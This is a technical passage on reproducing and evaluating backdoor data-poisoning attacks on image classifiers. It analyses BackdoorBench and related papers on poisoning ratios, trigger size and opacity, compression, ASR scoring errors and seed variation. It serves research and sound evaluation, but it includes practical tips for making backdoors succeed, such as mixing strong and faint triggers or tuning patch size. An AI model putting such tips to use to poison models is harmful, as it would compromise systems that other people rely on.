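Wu and colleagues also ran two attacks on the full ImageNet with PreAct-ResNet18. They poisoned only 0.1% of the training set, because a higher ratio would have given the target class far more poisoned images than clean ones. BadNets reached an ASR of 75.86% and Blended 98.59%, compared with 1.23% and 56.11% on CIFAR-10 at the same ratio. But 0.1% is about 1,280 images on ImageNet and only 50 on CIFAR-10, so ImageNet is not necessarily easier to attack.

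The BadNets result on ImageNet also needs checking. The attack failed on about 24% of triggered pictures, yet robust accuracy was only 0.33%. The trigger is a small patch, so the network should still recognise many of the pictures on which the attack failed. If it matched its clean accuracy of 69.21% on them, robust accuracy would be about 17%. The test code may have processed triggered pictures differently from clean ones, or the reported robust accuracy may be wrong. The apparent loss of three points in clean accuracy is weak evidence about the attacks, because Wu and colleagues took the baseline of 72.33% from a public list of results.

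### Triggers that do not survive compression

Lossy compression, such as JPEG, discards fine detail to make picture files smaller. In *Backdoor Attacks under Lossy Compression*, Li, Chen and Chen (2026) tested the effect of compressing all pictures, clean and poisoned, before training. They enlarged CIFAR-10 and GTSRB pictures to 64×64 and compressed them with a neural-network codec. The table shows the resulting ASR for three faint triggers, including FTrojan, which slightly changes a picture's frequencies.

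| Attack | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, MobileNetV2 | GTSRB, ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTrojan | 12.53% | 10.71% | 30.61% |
| WaNet | 77.58% | 16.74% | 72.32% |
| BppAttack | 44.17% | 13.07% | 42.25% |

Two conventional codecs, JPEG 2000 and BPG, gave similar results on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18. Narcissus, whose trigger also consists of small pixel changes, reached an ASR of only 17.27% on GTSRB. Li and colleagues attribute the failures to the loss of high frequencies, where many faint triggers lie. Stronger compression lowered the ASR further, as did filtering high frequencies out of the triggered test images, and both results support this explanation. WaNet was the most robust attack on ResNet-18, probably because a warp also moves larger shapes, but its result on MobileNetV2 shows that this advantage depends on the network.

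If a reproduction script saves poisoned images as JPEGs and reloads them for training, the compression can destroy a faint trigger, and the low ASR would then look like a failure of the attack. Saving the images in a lossless format such as PNG avoids this. Li and colleagues did not report the ASR of BadNets or Blended after compression, so their results do not show how well these more visible triggers survive it.

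## Setting the poisoning ratio and trigger strength

After fixing the dataset, network and training recipe, a tester still has to decide how many images to poison and how strong to make the trigger. Changing either setting can move the attack success rate (ASR) from almost 0% to almost 100%, and most of that change often happens within a narrow range of values for the setting.

### Success at different poisoning ratios

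For the 2022 BackdoorBench, Wu and colleagues ran BadNets and Blended on CIFAR-10 with PreAct-ResNet18 at five poisoning ratios.

| Poisoning ratio | Poisoned images | ASR, BadNets | ASR, Blended | Clean accuracy, BadNets | Clean accuracy, Blended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50 | 1.23% | 56.11% | 93.61% | 93.80% |
| 0.5% | 250 | 50.06% | 93.30% | 93.76% | 93.68% |
| 1% | 500 | 74.73% | 94.88% | 93.14% | 93.76% |
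| 5% | 2,500 | 88.74% | 99.62% | 92.64% | 93.67% |
| 10% | 5,000 | 95.03% | 99.92% | 91.32% | 93.47% |

At a poisoning ratio of 0.1%, BadNets essentially failed, since ordinary errors alone would put about 0.7% of clean pictures in the target class, while Blended worked on more than half of the pictures. The gap between their success rates was 55 percentage points at 0.1%, 43 at 0.5%, 20 at 1%, 11 at 5% and 5 at 10%. Researchers who tested only at 10% would therefore conclude that the two attacks are about equally strong, and would miss that one is far stronger at 0.5%.

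The steep rise at low ratios probably occurs because so few batches contain a poisoned image. With batches of 128, a ratio of 0.1% puts one poisoned image into about every eighth batch, whereas 10% puts about 13 into every batch. Wu and colleagues counted how often the network forgot a training image, meaning that it classified the image according to its label in one epoch but not in the next. In many cases, it forgot poisoned images more frequently than clean ones at ratios of 0.1% and 0.5%, and less frequently at 5% and 10%.

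They also repeated the ratio experiments with five random seeds. Without a defence, the curves kept nearly the same shape and the spread was small, so the steep rise does not depend on a single run. However, which pictures are poisoned can matter at low ratios. In the extended benchmark, Wu and colleagues compared random selection with three rules based on how uncertain a clean model was about each picture. At a ratio of 1%, random selection and the rule that picks pictures where the model's top two classes are nearly tied generally beat the other two rules. At 10%, most of the rules gave similar results. Anyone who uses such a rule when reproducing an attack should therefore report it, especially with results at 1% or below.

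### Patch size and wave frequency

The 2022 benchmark also varied one setting per attack while keeping the rest fixed. It changed the width of the square patch for BadNets and the number of waves across the image for SIG. The table gives the ASR on CIFAR-10. The BadNets score for a 3×3 patch is identical to the score above for a 10% poisoning ratio, so these runs almost certainly used 10%.

| Attack and network | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
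|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, patch width in pixels, PreAct-ResNet18 | 64.61% | 90.23% | 95.03% | 96.94% | 97.87% |
| BadNets, patch width in pixels, VGG-19 | 76.44% | 93.76% | 95.77% | 96.73% | 97.03% |
| SIG, number of waves, PreAct-ResNet18 | 48.31% | 83.22% | 90.11% | 97.16% | 97.18% |
| SIG, number of waves, VGG-19 | 41.61% | 74.87% | 88.27% | 98.03% | 99.50% |

Widening the patch from one pixel to two added 26 points on PreAct-ResNet18, while going from four to five added less than one. The default 3×3 patch is therefore past the steepest part of the curve, at least at this high poisoning ratio. Patch size mattered much less on GTSRB, where the same network reached 92.25% with a single pixel and 97.49% with a 5×5 patch.

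The clean accuracy of the BadNets models rose with patch size. A likely explanation is the random crop described in the previous section. If the code stamps the patch before cropping, the crop completely removes small patches more often than large ones. The middle column below extends the earlier count for the 3×3 square to other sizes.

| Patch | Crops that remove it | Clean accuracy, PreAct-ResNet18 |
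|---|---|---|
| 1×1 | 69% | 88.81% |
| 2×2 | 56% | 90.20% |
| 3×3 | 40% | 91.32% |
| 4×4 | 21% | 92.12% |
| 5×5 | 0% | 93.24% |

Without an attack, the benchmark's network reaches 93.65% accuracy. The drop in clean accuracy is almost proportional to the share of poisoned pictures that have lost their patch, as expected if those pictures act as wrongly labelled data. This would also explain why clean accuracy fell as the ratio rose for BadNets but hardly fell for Blended, whose overlay survives any crop. Wu and colleagues did not test this explanation, but training the 1×1 attack without crops would settle it. If it is right, the curve for patch size partly reflects how well the patch survives augmentation, and it should be flatter without crops.

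Clean accuracy in the SIG runs was only about 84.5% at all five frequencies, so these models had probably stopped recognizing the airplane class, as SIG models seem to do at a 10% ratio. The SIG curve may look different at a more sensible ratio. Its rise is still plausible, because a single wave across the picture resembles the gradual shading that ordinary lighting produces, while several narrow stripes are more distinctive. The benchmark's default of six waves is just outside the tested range, apparently on the flat part of the curve.

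### Settings without a steady trend

The third attack tested was the Input-aware attack, whose mask density limits how much of the image the trigger can cover. Tripling the density consistently strengthened the attack on only one of four combinations of dataset and network.

| Dataset and network | 0.032 | 0.048 | 0.064 | 0.08 | 0.096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PreAct-ResNet18 | 89.22% | 91.81% | 92.30% | 95.97% | 95.58% |
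| CIFAR-10, VGG-19 | 96.77% | 94.98% | 85.72% | 97.00% | 96.52% |
| GTSRB, PreAct-ResNet18 | 97.36% | 96.67% | 88.88% | 96.65% | 97.24% |
| GTSRB, VGG-19 | 88.97% | 60.09% | 89.63% | 86.45% | 67.77% |

On GTSRB with VGG-19, the ASR varied between 60.09% and 89.63%, with no clear trend across densities. Each value seems to come from one run, and the attack trains a trigger generator and a classifier together, so chance differences in training may explain much of the variation. Someone who tried five densities and reported the best result could gain up to about 30 points over someone who tried only one, without necessarily having found a better setting. Only repeated runs at each density could separate the effect of density from chance.

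In the extended benchmark, Wu and colleagues varied settings for more attacks on CIFAR-10 with PreAct-ResNet18. BppAttack grew stronger as it left fewer colour levels, and the label-consistent attack weakened sharply when its patch was below 0.2 of full amplitude. For two other attacks, one setting mattered much more than the other. WaNet needed a large enough grid of control points before any other adjustment had an effect, and TrojanNN needed a patch designed to activate enough neurons. A tester who varies only the minor setting could wrongly conclude that the attack is insensitive to strength or does not work at all.

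### Size, position and colour together

Varying one setting at a time cannot show how settings interact. Truong, Jones and colleagues (2020) had earlier attempted a broader comparison in *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers*. They fine-tuned three ImageNet-trained networks on CIFAR-10 and on 4,242 flower pictures in five classes. Their four triggers were a black square in a fixed place, the same square in a random place, a faint sine wave, and a faint overlay computed from the directions in which the training pictures vary least. They ran each combination of network, trigger and target class once, for a total of 180 runs.

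The two squares worked best on the flower dataset, while the sine wave and the fixed square worked best on CIFAR-10, so the ranking of triggers depended on the dataset. The choice of trigger changed the ASR a lot but clean accuracy very little, so a tester cannot use clean accuracy to judge whether a trigger is strong enough.

Truong and colleagues defined the poisoning ratio as the share of the target class that they replaced with poisoned pictures from other classes, usually 10%. The ratio needs converting to a share of the whole training set before it is compared with later work. On the flowers, 10% of the target class meant 67 to 98 pictures, or 1.7% to 2.5% of the training set, depending on the class. On CIFAR-10 it means 1% of the training set, while BackdoorBench's 10% means 10% of the training set. Confusion over the denominator can therefore arise with label-changing attacks as well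 as clean-label ones. Replacing pictures also leaves class sizes unchanged, whereas relabelling them in place makes the target class larger.

In their 2023 study of trigger design, Abad and colleagues varied four settings of BadNets in combination:

- **Size:** 4%, 6% or 8% of the picture's width and height.
- **Position:** one of the four corners or the middle.
- **Colour:** black, white or a randomly chosen green. The handwritten digits of MNIST had no green version.
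- **Poisoning ratio:** 0.5%, 1%, 1.5% or 2%.

The experiments used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet with four networks (AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-19 and ResNet-152), and each run was repeated five times. All networks started from ImageNet weights, most of which stayed frozen during training.

Their main finding is that trigger size mattered more than the poisoning ratio. On CIFAR-10, with a 1% ratio and a black square in the bottom-right corner, enlarging the square from 6% to 8% of the image's width raised ResNet-152's ASR from about 40% to over 90%. A higher ratio also raised ASR a lot with small squares, but made little difference with the largest ones. The comparison is reasonably fair because the square's area and the ratio both grew fourfold across the range tested.

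However, the finding applies to small patches. Even the largest square was narrower, relative to the picture, than the standard BadNets patch, which covers 3 of 32 pixels, or 9.4% of the width. In the BackdoorBench results, ASR also rises fastest with patch size below that size. Over the benchmark's wider range of ratios, the ratio had a larger effect than patch size. Raising the ratio from 0.1% to 10% increased the ASR of BadNets by 94 points, while enlarging the patch from 1×1 to 5×5 increased it by 33. Neither setting is more important in general, because the effect of each depends on its range and on the value of the other. The frozen weights may also have made size more important, since a network that cannot adapt its early layers to a tiny patch has to rely on features it learned from ImageNet.

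No trigger position or colour was best in every case. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, squares narrower than 8% worked worse in the middle than in the corners. On Tiny ImageNet, the attack mostly failed in the corners and worked in the middle. Abad and colleagues suggest that this is because objects in Tiny ImageNet are often off-centre. Black squares failed in the corners of MNIST images, where the background is already black. Green sometimes helped where the other colours failed. In the corners of Tiny ImageNet images, where the ASR was mostly around 0%, the largest green squares reached up to 40%. A benchmark's conventional white square in the bottom-right corner therefore favours some datasets over others, and a low score may reflect its placement.

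They also ran SSBA and WaNet with the same frozen networks. At a 2% poisoning ratio, the highest ASR was 99% for BadNets, 90% for SSBA and 59% for WaNet. At 0.5%, SSBA reached at most 50% and WaNet at most 12%. Subtle triggers that cover the whole image therefore needed more poisoned images than a visible patch. BackdoorBench found the opposite order for BadNets and Blended, but Blended's overlay is plainly visible at its default opacity. Covering the whole image therefore does not by itself make a trigger strong or weak.

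### Different strengths in training and testing

All these experiments used the same trigger strength for training and testing. Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Training-Inference Trigger Intensity in Backdoor Attacks*, varied the two separately. For each attack, they trained one model at each training strength and tested it at each test strength. They covered seven attacks: BadNets, Blended, SIG, WaNet, BppAttack, an attack that uses JPEG compression as its trigger, and one that uses photo filters. Most runs used a ResNet-18 and a poisoning ratio of 5%.

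The table shows part of the grid for BadNets on CIFAR-10, with a white square at different opacities.

| Training opacity | Tested at 0.2 | Tested at 0.3 | Tested at 0.5 | Tested at 0.7 | Tested at 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 13.29% | 16.88% | 21.55% | 23.86% | 25.89% |
| 0.3 | 88.95% | 98.72% | 99.98% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 42.71% | 92.35% | 99.88% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.7 | 10.56% | 20.78% | 98.66% | 99.98% | 100% |
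| 1.0 | 9.90% | 10.25% | 46.49% | 97.01% | 99.98% |

A score of about 10% here means the trigger has no effect, because Lin and colleagues apparently counted test images that already belong to the target class, which make up a tenth of CIFAR-10.

A model trained with the trigger at 0.3 opacity also responded to every stronger version, but a model trained at full opacity almost never responded to it at 0.3. When trained at 0.2, the network hardly learned the backdoor, and even a fully opaque test trigger reached an attack success rate of only 25.89%. The best training strength for a given test trigger is therefore often fairly weak, but still strong enough for the network to learn.

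Blended followed the same pattern. With the Hello Kitty overlay, training at 0.1 and testing at 0.2 gave an ASR of 99.80%, while training at 0.2 and testing at 0.1 gave 21.13%. Wu and colleagues found the same asymmetry for Blended in both versions of BackdoorBench, and for SIG in the extended one, so the asymmetry does not depend on one codebase. Lin and colleagues found that, in a backdoored network, the neurons involved in the backdoor separated triggered pictures from clean ones more clearly as the test trigger grew stronger. A network trained only on a strong trigger probably does not learn to react to a faint one.

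Lin et al. present these results as a challenge to the belief that attacks work best when the training and test triggers are identical, but Chen et al., Barni et al., and Turner et al. had trained with faint triggers and tested with stronger ones years earlier. Lin et al.'s new contribution is the full grid, which shows where this tactic stops working.

Patch size was an exception to the rule that stronger test triggers work better. A model trained with a cartoon picture 3 pixels wide as the patch had an ASR of 96.07% when the test patch was the same width, but 48.13% when it was 10 pixels wide. Lin and colleagues attribute such failures to poor overlap between the training and test triggers. Enlarging a patch moves its details to other pixels, whereas raising its opacity leaves them in place. A tester who wants a stronger test trigger should therefore try raising the opacity before changing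 the size.

WaNet's ASR changes sharply around its original strength of 0.5. On CIFAR-10, training and testing at 0.4 gave an ASR of 22.34%, and 0.6 gave 94.06%, so a small error in scaling the warp could decide whether the attack works. For BppAttack, Lin and colleagues left out the special training procedure and only poisoned the data. With the default of 5 bits per colour channel, the attack failed, with an ASR of 10.84%. The ASR reached 85.77% only at 3 bits, or eight levels per channel. Tajalli and colleagues, who kept the procedure, had measured 99.8% at the same 5% poisoning ratio. The two groups' recipes also differed in other ways, but the size of the gap suggests that the default trigger depends heavily on the procedure.

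The thresholds will vary with the set-up. The networks in these experiments classified fewer than 88% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with about 94% for a typical ResNet-18, possibly because Lin and colleagues trained without crops and flips. They also tested BadNets on seven other networks. Six behaved much like ResNet-18, but SimpleViT, a vision transformer, still reached 70.24% at a test opacity of 0.2 after training at full opacity.

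### Mixing strong and faint triggers

An attacker may not know how strong the trigger will be at test time, for example because a camera or compression weakens it. Lin and colleagues therefore poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with BadNets, giving half of the poisoned images a strong trigger and the other half a faint one at an opacity of 0.1. They tested each model at ten opacities from 0.1 to 1.0 and recorded the lowest ASR.

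| Training opacities | Lowest ASR | Average ASR |
|---|---|---|
| One opacity | 10.61% | 84.67% |
| 0.4 and 0.1 | 89.29% | 98.76% |
| 0.7 and 0.1 | 92.77% | 99.08% |
| 1.0 and 0.1 | 66.98% | 92.83% |

Mixing opacities raised the worst case from 10.61%, a level at which the trigger has no effect, to 92.77%. The abstract attributes the 92.77% to opacities of 1.0 and 0.1, but the detailed results list it under 0.7 and 0.1. Someone who uses the abstract's opacities should expect about 67%.

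The first row also combines results from two models. According to the full grid, the 10.61% comes from a model trained at 0.7 and the 84.67% from one trained at 0.4. The comparison leaves out models trained at 0.2 and 0.3, which had slightly better worst cases of 16.16% and 11.73%. These are still close to complete failure, so mixing does help.

Training only at opacity 0.1 did not work at any test opacity. Images with this faint trigger helped only when mixed with stronger ones, perhaps because the network learns the trigger's location from the strong version and then learns from the faint one to respond to a weaker signal. The stronger trigger also has to be strong enough, since a mix of 0.2 and 0.1 had a worst-case success rate of only 14.53%.

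Mismatched strengths also made the attacks harder to catch for several of the detectors that Lin and colleagues tested.

### Choosing points on the curve

A comparison of attacks is useful when it shows how ASR varies with the poisoning ratio and trigger strength, and when its conclusions are based on points where ASR is neither near zero nor close to 100%. Near zero, a weak attack can't be distinguished from a completely broken reimplementation, and near 100%, the differences between strong attacks disappear.

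In the BackdoorBench results, a 10% poisoning ratio is poor for comparing BadNets with Blended because both attacks are close to the maximum success rate. BadNets fails at 0.1%, and Blended already reaches a 93.30% success rate at 0.5%. The most informative ratios for this pair are probably between 0.1% and 0.5%, where the benchmark has no measurements. Testing both attacks at 0.2% and 0.3% would likely be more useful than rerunning them at 5% and 10%.

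Another option is to fix the ASR and report how many poisoned images each attack needs to reach it. To reach an ASR of 90%, Blended needed between 50 and 250 images and BadNets between 2,500 and 5,000, so BadNets needed at least ten times as many. This measure avoids the ceiling on ASR, and readers can understand it without knowing the dataset's size.

Testers need to find the useful range through a pilot run with their own recipe. With Tajalli and colleagues' recipe, BadNets already reached a 100% attack success rate at a 0.3% poisoning ratio, so a tester would have to poison fewer images or weaken the patch to see any differences.

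A higher poisoning ratio can also compensate for a weaker trigger, and vice versa, so results from varying one apply only at the value used for the other. Lin and colleagues found that BadNets with a trigger opacity of 0.2 in both training and testing had an ASR of 13.29% at a 5% ratio and 70.66% at 10%. At full opacity, doubling the ratio barely changed the ASR.

Points on the steep part of the curve need more repeated runs. Lin and colleagues report what appears to be the same 10% experiment twice. At an opacity of 0.2, the ASR was 70.66% in one report and 81.72% in the other, while at 0.3 it was 99.67% and 99.71%. A ten-point difference between two attacks on the steep part could therefore be chance, even though real differences are easiest to see there.

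Training uses most of the compute, so it makes sense to test each model at many trigger strengths. Five poisoning ratios and three training strengths require 15 trained models per attack and seed. Testing each model at ten strengths requires more passes over the test images but no further training.

The points should also cover the whole range a later experiment will use, because the curve does not always rise. Adap-Patch became weaker on CIFAR-10 when the attacker poisoned more images, and some defences remove a backdoor more easily at a high ratio than at a moderate one.

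## Computing attack success and repeating runs

The attack success rate (ASR) depends on which test images the tester counts and on the random seed used in training. On CIFAR-10, counting images that already belong to the target class gives a completely failed attack an ASR of about 10%. Changing only the seed has changed WaNet's ASR by 36 percentage points.

### The scoring procedure

For an attack with one target class, a tester can compute the ASR in four steps:

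1. Remove the images that already belong to the target class from the test set. On CIFAR-10, this leaves 9,000 of the 10,000 images.
2. Add the trigger to every remaining image, at the strength the attack specifies for testing.
3. Apply the usual test processing, such as normalisation, without random crops or flips.
4. Run the model from the last epoch, and divide the number of images it assigns to the target class by the number of triggered images.

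The example code in BackdoorBench's *Build Your Own Backdoor Attack* removes the target class in the same way. Printing the number of images scored is a simple way to check this. On CIFAR-10, a count of 10,000 means the code included the target class, and 8,960 with a batch size of 128 means it probably dropped the last, incomplete batch. In an all-to-all attack, every image gets a new label, so all 10,000 count.

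Corallo, Conti and colleagues (2026), in *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?*, define a stricter score, which also leaves out images that the model gets wrong before the trigger is added:

$$\text{ASR}_{\text{strict}} = \frac{\#\{f(x)=y,\; y\neq t,\; f(T(x))=t\}}{\#\{f(x)=y,\; y\neq t\}}$$

Here # counts test images, and the other symbols mean the same as in the ordinary ASR. The stricter rule prevents a model's ordinary mistakes from counting as attack successes. It changes little on CIFAR-10, where it keeps about 8,460 of the 9,000 images for a model with 94% clean accuracy. On Tiny ImageNet, where BackdoorBench's main network has clean accuracy below 58%, it discards over 40% of the images. Each model is then scored on a different set of images, so the ordinary rule is better for comparing attacks, and the strict score can be reported alongside it.

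For all-to-all attacks, Corallo and colleagues count any change from a correct to an incorrect answer as a success. Suppose the model first classifies 100 images correctly, and the trigger then sends 80 to the intended class and 8 to some other wrong class. The ASR is 88% by their rule and 80% by the usual one.

Lin and colleagues found that using a stronger trigger in testing than in training often raises the ASR. If an attack does this, the paper should report the ASR at both strengths.

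### The last epoch or the best one

BackdoorBench's example code tests the model after every epoch and saves the final one. Reporting the epoch with the highest ASR instead would inflate the result. If the ASR varied independently around 70% over the last 20 epochs, with a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest of the 20 would average nearly 76%. The real inflation is usually smaller because scores from neighbouring epochs are not independent, but it is largest for unstable attacks.

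Picking the best epoch also gives too much control to an attacker who only supplies poisoned data, because that attacker cannot decide when the victim stops training. The victim might keep the epoch with the best accuracy on held-out clean images, and a tester can imitate this with a validation set. Corallo and colleagues set aside 20% of the training images for choosing models and attack settings, and used the test set only for the final scores. An attacker who controls training could select an epoch by ASR, but should also use validation images for this. In every case, the clean accuracy and the ASR have to come from the same epoch so that they describe the same model.

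### Counting the target class by mistake

If the tester leaves the target class in, the reported score R mixes two groups of images:

$$R = (1-p)\,A + p\,h$$

A is the true ASR, p is the target class's share of the test set, and h is the share of triggered target-class images that the model still assigns to that class. Usually h is close to 1, because both the trigger and the image's content lead the model to predict that class. With p = 0.1 and h = 1, including target-class images raises a true ASR of 50% to a measured 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 100 = 55%.

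| Test set | Target class's share | A true 0% reads as | A true 50% reads as |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 10% | 55% |
| MNIST, target 0 | 9.8% | 9.8% | 54.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 1% | 1% | 50.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.5% | 0.5% | 50.25% |

The error is almost zero for strong attacks, since a true success rate of 99% on CIFAR-10 is measured as 99.1%. It mainly affects weak attacks and low poisoning ratios. It also makes an attack look weaker on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, even if it failed equally on both.

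Readers can approximately correct the error by taking h as 1 and computing A = (R − p) / (1 − p). By this formula, a reported ASR of 13.29% on CIFAR-10 corresponds to a true ASR of about 3.7%.

### Signs of the error in published results

If failed attacks in a table never score below the target class's share of the test set, this suggests that the attack success rate includes images already in the target class. In a grid by Lin and colleagues for BadNets on MNIST, no value falls below 9.8%. MNIST has 10,000 test digits, of which 980 are zeros, so we would expect this pattern if the target class was 0 and the zeros were counted.

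One column of the grid also provides a more direct test. It uses a test trigger with zero opacity, which leaves the images unchanged. The models assigned 9.8% or 9.9% of these images to the target class. Because the models classify clean digits almost perfectly, this could not have happened if images of the target digit had been removed.

Lin and colleagues describe a score of about 10% on CIFAR-10 as random guessing. Guessing among ten classes would give 10%, but it does not explain the scores on their other datasets. On the face dataset CelebA, which they divided into eight classes, failed attacks scored about 28%, whereas guessing would give 12.5%. Counting images already in the target class as successes would explain this if that class contained about 28% of the test faces. On GTSRB, some scores were as low as 0.02%, far below the 2.3% expected from guessing among 43 classes. Counting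 target-class images does not fully explain these scores either. If the target was class 0, which makes up about 0.5% of the training images, the lowest scores should be near 0.5% unless the models misclassified most of those signs. The counting explanation is therefore an inference, and anyone relying on the low scores should check the target class and the scoring code.

A failed attack can score close to zero when the target class is excluded. In BackdoorBench's results, BadNets at a 0.1% poisoning ratio scored 1.23%, which would be nearly impossible if the target class, airplanes, were included. The 11.5% that Pang and colleagues reported for a faint moving patch on CIFAR-10 may come from counting target-class images rather than from guessing.

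Even when a paper gives a correct formula, its code may not follow it. In two of the tasks that Corallo and colleagues used, a model receives an image of one digit and a second digit as a number, and must output their sum or product. The FTrojan attack failed on both tasks. The table compares its reported ASR on an ordinary neural network with the share of digit pairs whose correct answer is already the target.

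| Target answer | Digit pairs with this answer, out of 100 | Reported ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Sum 0 | 1 | 1.0% |
| Sum 9 | 10 | 10.2% |
| Sum 13 | 6 | 5.9% |
| Product 0 | 19 | 19.0% |
| Product 1 | 1 | 1.1% |
| Product 13 | 0 | 0.0% |
| Product 24 | 4 | 3.8% |
| Product 81 | 1 | 1.0% |

All eight scores match to within a few tenths of a point. The printed formula excludes examples whose answer is already the target, but the results look as though the code included them. The code is public, so this can be checked. Including those examples would barely change the scores of successful attacks, but a reader could take the 19% success rate as evidence of a weak backdoor when there was probably none.

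### Variation between seeds

A random seed fixes the parts of a run that are left to chance, such as the network's starting weights, the order of the training images and often the choice of images to poison. Tajalli and colleagues ran four attacks on CIFAR-10 with five seeds each, using a ResNet-18 and a 5% poisoning ratio. The ASR of BadNets, Blended and BppAttack varied by less than 0.5 percentage points. WaNet's ASR ranged from 63.6% to 99.8%, and two of its five runs produced a weaker backdoor.

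Their main results come from one run per configuration. WaNet scored 98.5% in that run, so the main table alone does not show that the attack is unstable. The small variation of the other three attacks also calls for some caution, because all of them scored at least 99.8% in the main results and had almost no room to vary upwards. BppAttack may not be as stable at a 2% ratio, where its single run gave 69.5%.

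The 2022 version of BackdoorBench used seed 0 for all 8,000 evaluations, to make every result reproducible, according to Wu and colleagues. A fixed seed helps others confirm that they have installed the code correctly, but it cannot show whether the result is typical.

WaNet was also among the attacks in their five-seed comparison of poisoning ratios, where results without a defence varied little between seeds, so the two studies' findings seem to conflict. Tajalli and colleagues ran BackdoorBench's WaNet code with a different network and training recipe, either of which could have made training less stable. The variation between seeds measured with one recipe may therefore not apply to another.

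### Which images the attacker poisons

At a 1% ratio on CIFAR-10, the attacker poisons 500 of 50,000 images, and changing the seed usually changes which 500 are chosen. When Wu and colleagues compared ways of choosing these images for the extended BackdoorBench, two rules generally did worse than random selection at this ratio. One picked the images whose true class received the lowest probability from a clean model, and the other picked those whose predicted probabilities were most even across the classes. One possible reason is that such images are unusual, so the network learns the trigger from too narrow a range of images. At 10%, where most rules performed about the same, the selection is large enough to include more ordinary images.

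The experiment compares selection rules rather than repeated random draws, so it does not measure how much an ordinary run's result varies by chance. To measure that, a tester could draw three random lists of images and train with three seeds on each, for nine runs. Differences within a list would show the effect of the training seed, while differences between the lists' averages would suggest that the choice of images also matters. This requires code that sets the image-selection seed and the training seed separately.

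The choice of which images to poison can also be part of the attack. Early clean-label attacks poisoned a random subset, whereas *Wicked Oddities* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) selects images that make the attack more effective. A reproduction that picks images at random instead tests a different attack.

### How many runs to make

A few runs are enough to estimate the average success rate of a stable attack, but measuring how often an unstable attack fails takes many. If each run fails with probability q, the chance of seeing no failure in n runs is (1 − q)ⁿ. The last column below gives the highest failure rate still compatible with n successes in a row, at 95% confidence.

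| Runs | Chance of missing the problem if one run in five fails | Highest plausible failure rate after no failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 95% |
| 3 | 51% | 63% |
| 5 | 33% | 45% |
| 10 | 11% | 26% |
| 15 | 4% | 18% |

Five seeds are a reasonable start. If all five agree to within about a point, more runs will hardly change the average. If one is far from the rest, or the configuration lies on the steep part of the curve, 10 to 15 runs give a much better estimate of the failure rate. Tajalli and colleagues ran Adap-Patch 15 times at a 0.3% ratio, and 13 of the runs reached an ASR of at least 80%.

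Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues require far more repetition in their poisoning benchmark. Each score comes from 100 sets of poisoned images, built from set-ups that the benchmark fixes in advance. Leaderboard entrants must publish their poisoned data online so that others can confirm the result without making new poisons. Training 100 networks from scratch for every setting takes too much computation for most comparisons, but fixing the seeds in advance takes no extra computation and prevents testers from choosing favourable ones afterwards.

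Using more test images is no substitute for more runs. With 9,000 triggered images, the uncertainty from the choice of test images is about ±1 point at an ASR of 50% and ±0.2 points at 99%, both much smaller than WaNet's range of 36 points.

### What to report

The mean and standard deviation are sufficient when the runs cluster around one value, but they can mislead when some runs succeed and others fail. The following made-up example has two attacks with five runs each.

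| | ASR in each run | Mean | Standard deviation | Median | Runs below 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 79, 80, 81, 82, 82 | 80.8% | 1.3 | 81% | 0 of 5 |
| Attack B | 12, 97, 98, 98, 99 | 80.8% | 38.5 | 98% | 1 of 5 |

The means are identical, but attack A is moderately strong every time, while attack B usually works almost perfectly and occasionally fails. No run of attack B came close to the mean of 80.8%. The large standard deviation is a sign of this problem, and the share of failed runs shows it directly.

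This occurs in published results. For BadNets with target product 1, Corallo and colleagues report a mean ASR of 80.1% and a standard deviation of 39.5 points over five seeds. Four runs at 99.9% and one at 1.1% would produce these figures. For product 13, the mean was 59.9% and the standard deviation 48.9 points, which fits three successes and two complete failures. These reconstructions assume that the standard deviation divides by the number of runs. Dividing by one less, as in the table above, would give 44.2 points instead of 39.5 for product 1, so a paper should say which version it uses.

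The tester has to define a failed run before seeing the results. Tajalli and colleagues used cut-offs of 60% and 80% when they checked whether weak attacks affected their conclusions. None of their five WaNet runs failed at the 60% cut-off, but at least one failed at 80%. Listing all five scores takes only one line and doesn't depend on a cut-off.

Failed runs belong in the average unless the tester finds a fault in the code, such as a missing trigger. Repeating a run until it works would make attack B look like a reliable 98% attack. It also helps to save each run's seed, list of poisoned images and test predictions, as Tajalli and colleagues do. With the predictions and true labels, other researchers can recompute the ASR under a different scoring rule without retraining the model.

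## Checking a rebuilt attack against published numbers

A rebuilt attack rarely matches the original paper's score exactly. The tester has to decide whether the gap comes from chance, a known difference in set-up or a mistake. BadNets on CIFAR-10 is a difficult example. For the 2022 benchmark BackdoorBench, Wu and colleagues poisoned 250 images (0.5%) and measured an attack success rate (ASR) of 50.06%. Tajalli and colleagues ran BadNets with the benchmark's code, poisoned only 150 images (0.3%) and measured an ASR of 100%.

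### The BadNets mismatch, item by item

The table compares the benchmark's settings list with the appendix where Tajalli and colleagues describe their experiments. That appendix leaves the settings of individual attacks to a separate supplement.

| Item | Wu and colleagues | Tajalli and colleagues | Can it explain the gap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned images | 250 | 150 | No, fewer images should lower the ASR |
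| Target class | 0 | 0 | No |
| Momentum and weight decay | 0.9 and 0.0005 | Same | No |
| Network | PreAct-ResNet18 | ResNet-18 | Unlikely |
| Training length | 100 epochs, batches of 128 | 200 epochs, batches of 100 | Unlikely |
| Learning-rate schedule | Cosine | Tenfold cuts after epochs 100 and 150 | Unlikely |
| Starting learning rate | Not in the list | Not in the appendix | Unknown |
| Crops and flips | Not in the list | BackdoorBench's processing, without details | Unknown |
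| Code | 2022 release | BackdoorBench with "minor fixes" | Unknown |
| Trigger | 3×3 white square | Patch, pattern not in the appendix | Probably |

The scoring rule is not the cause either. Both groups report scores near 1% for failed attacks on ten-class datasets, so neither can have counted images from the target class.

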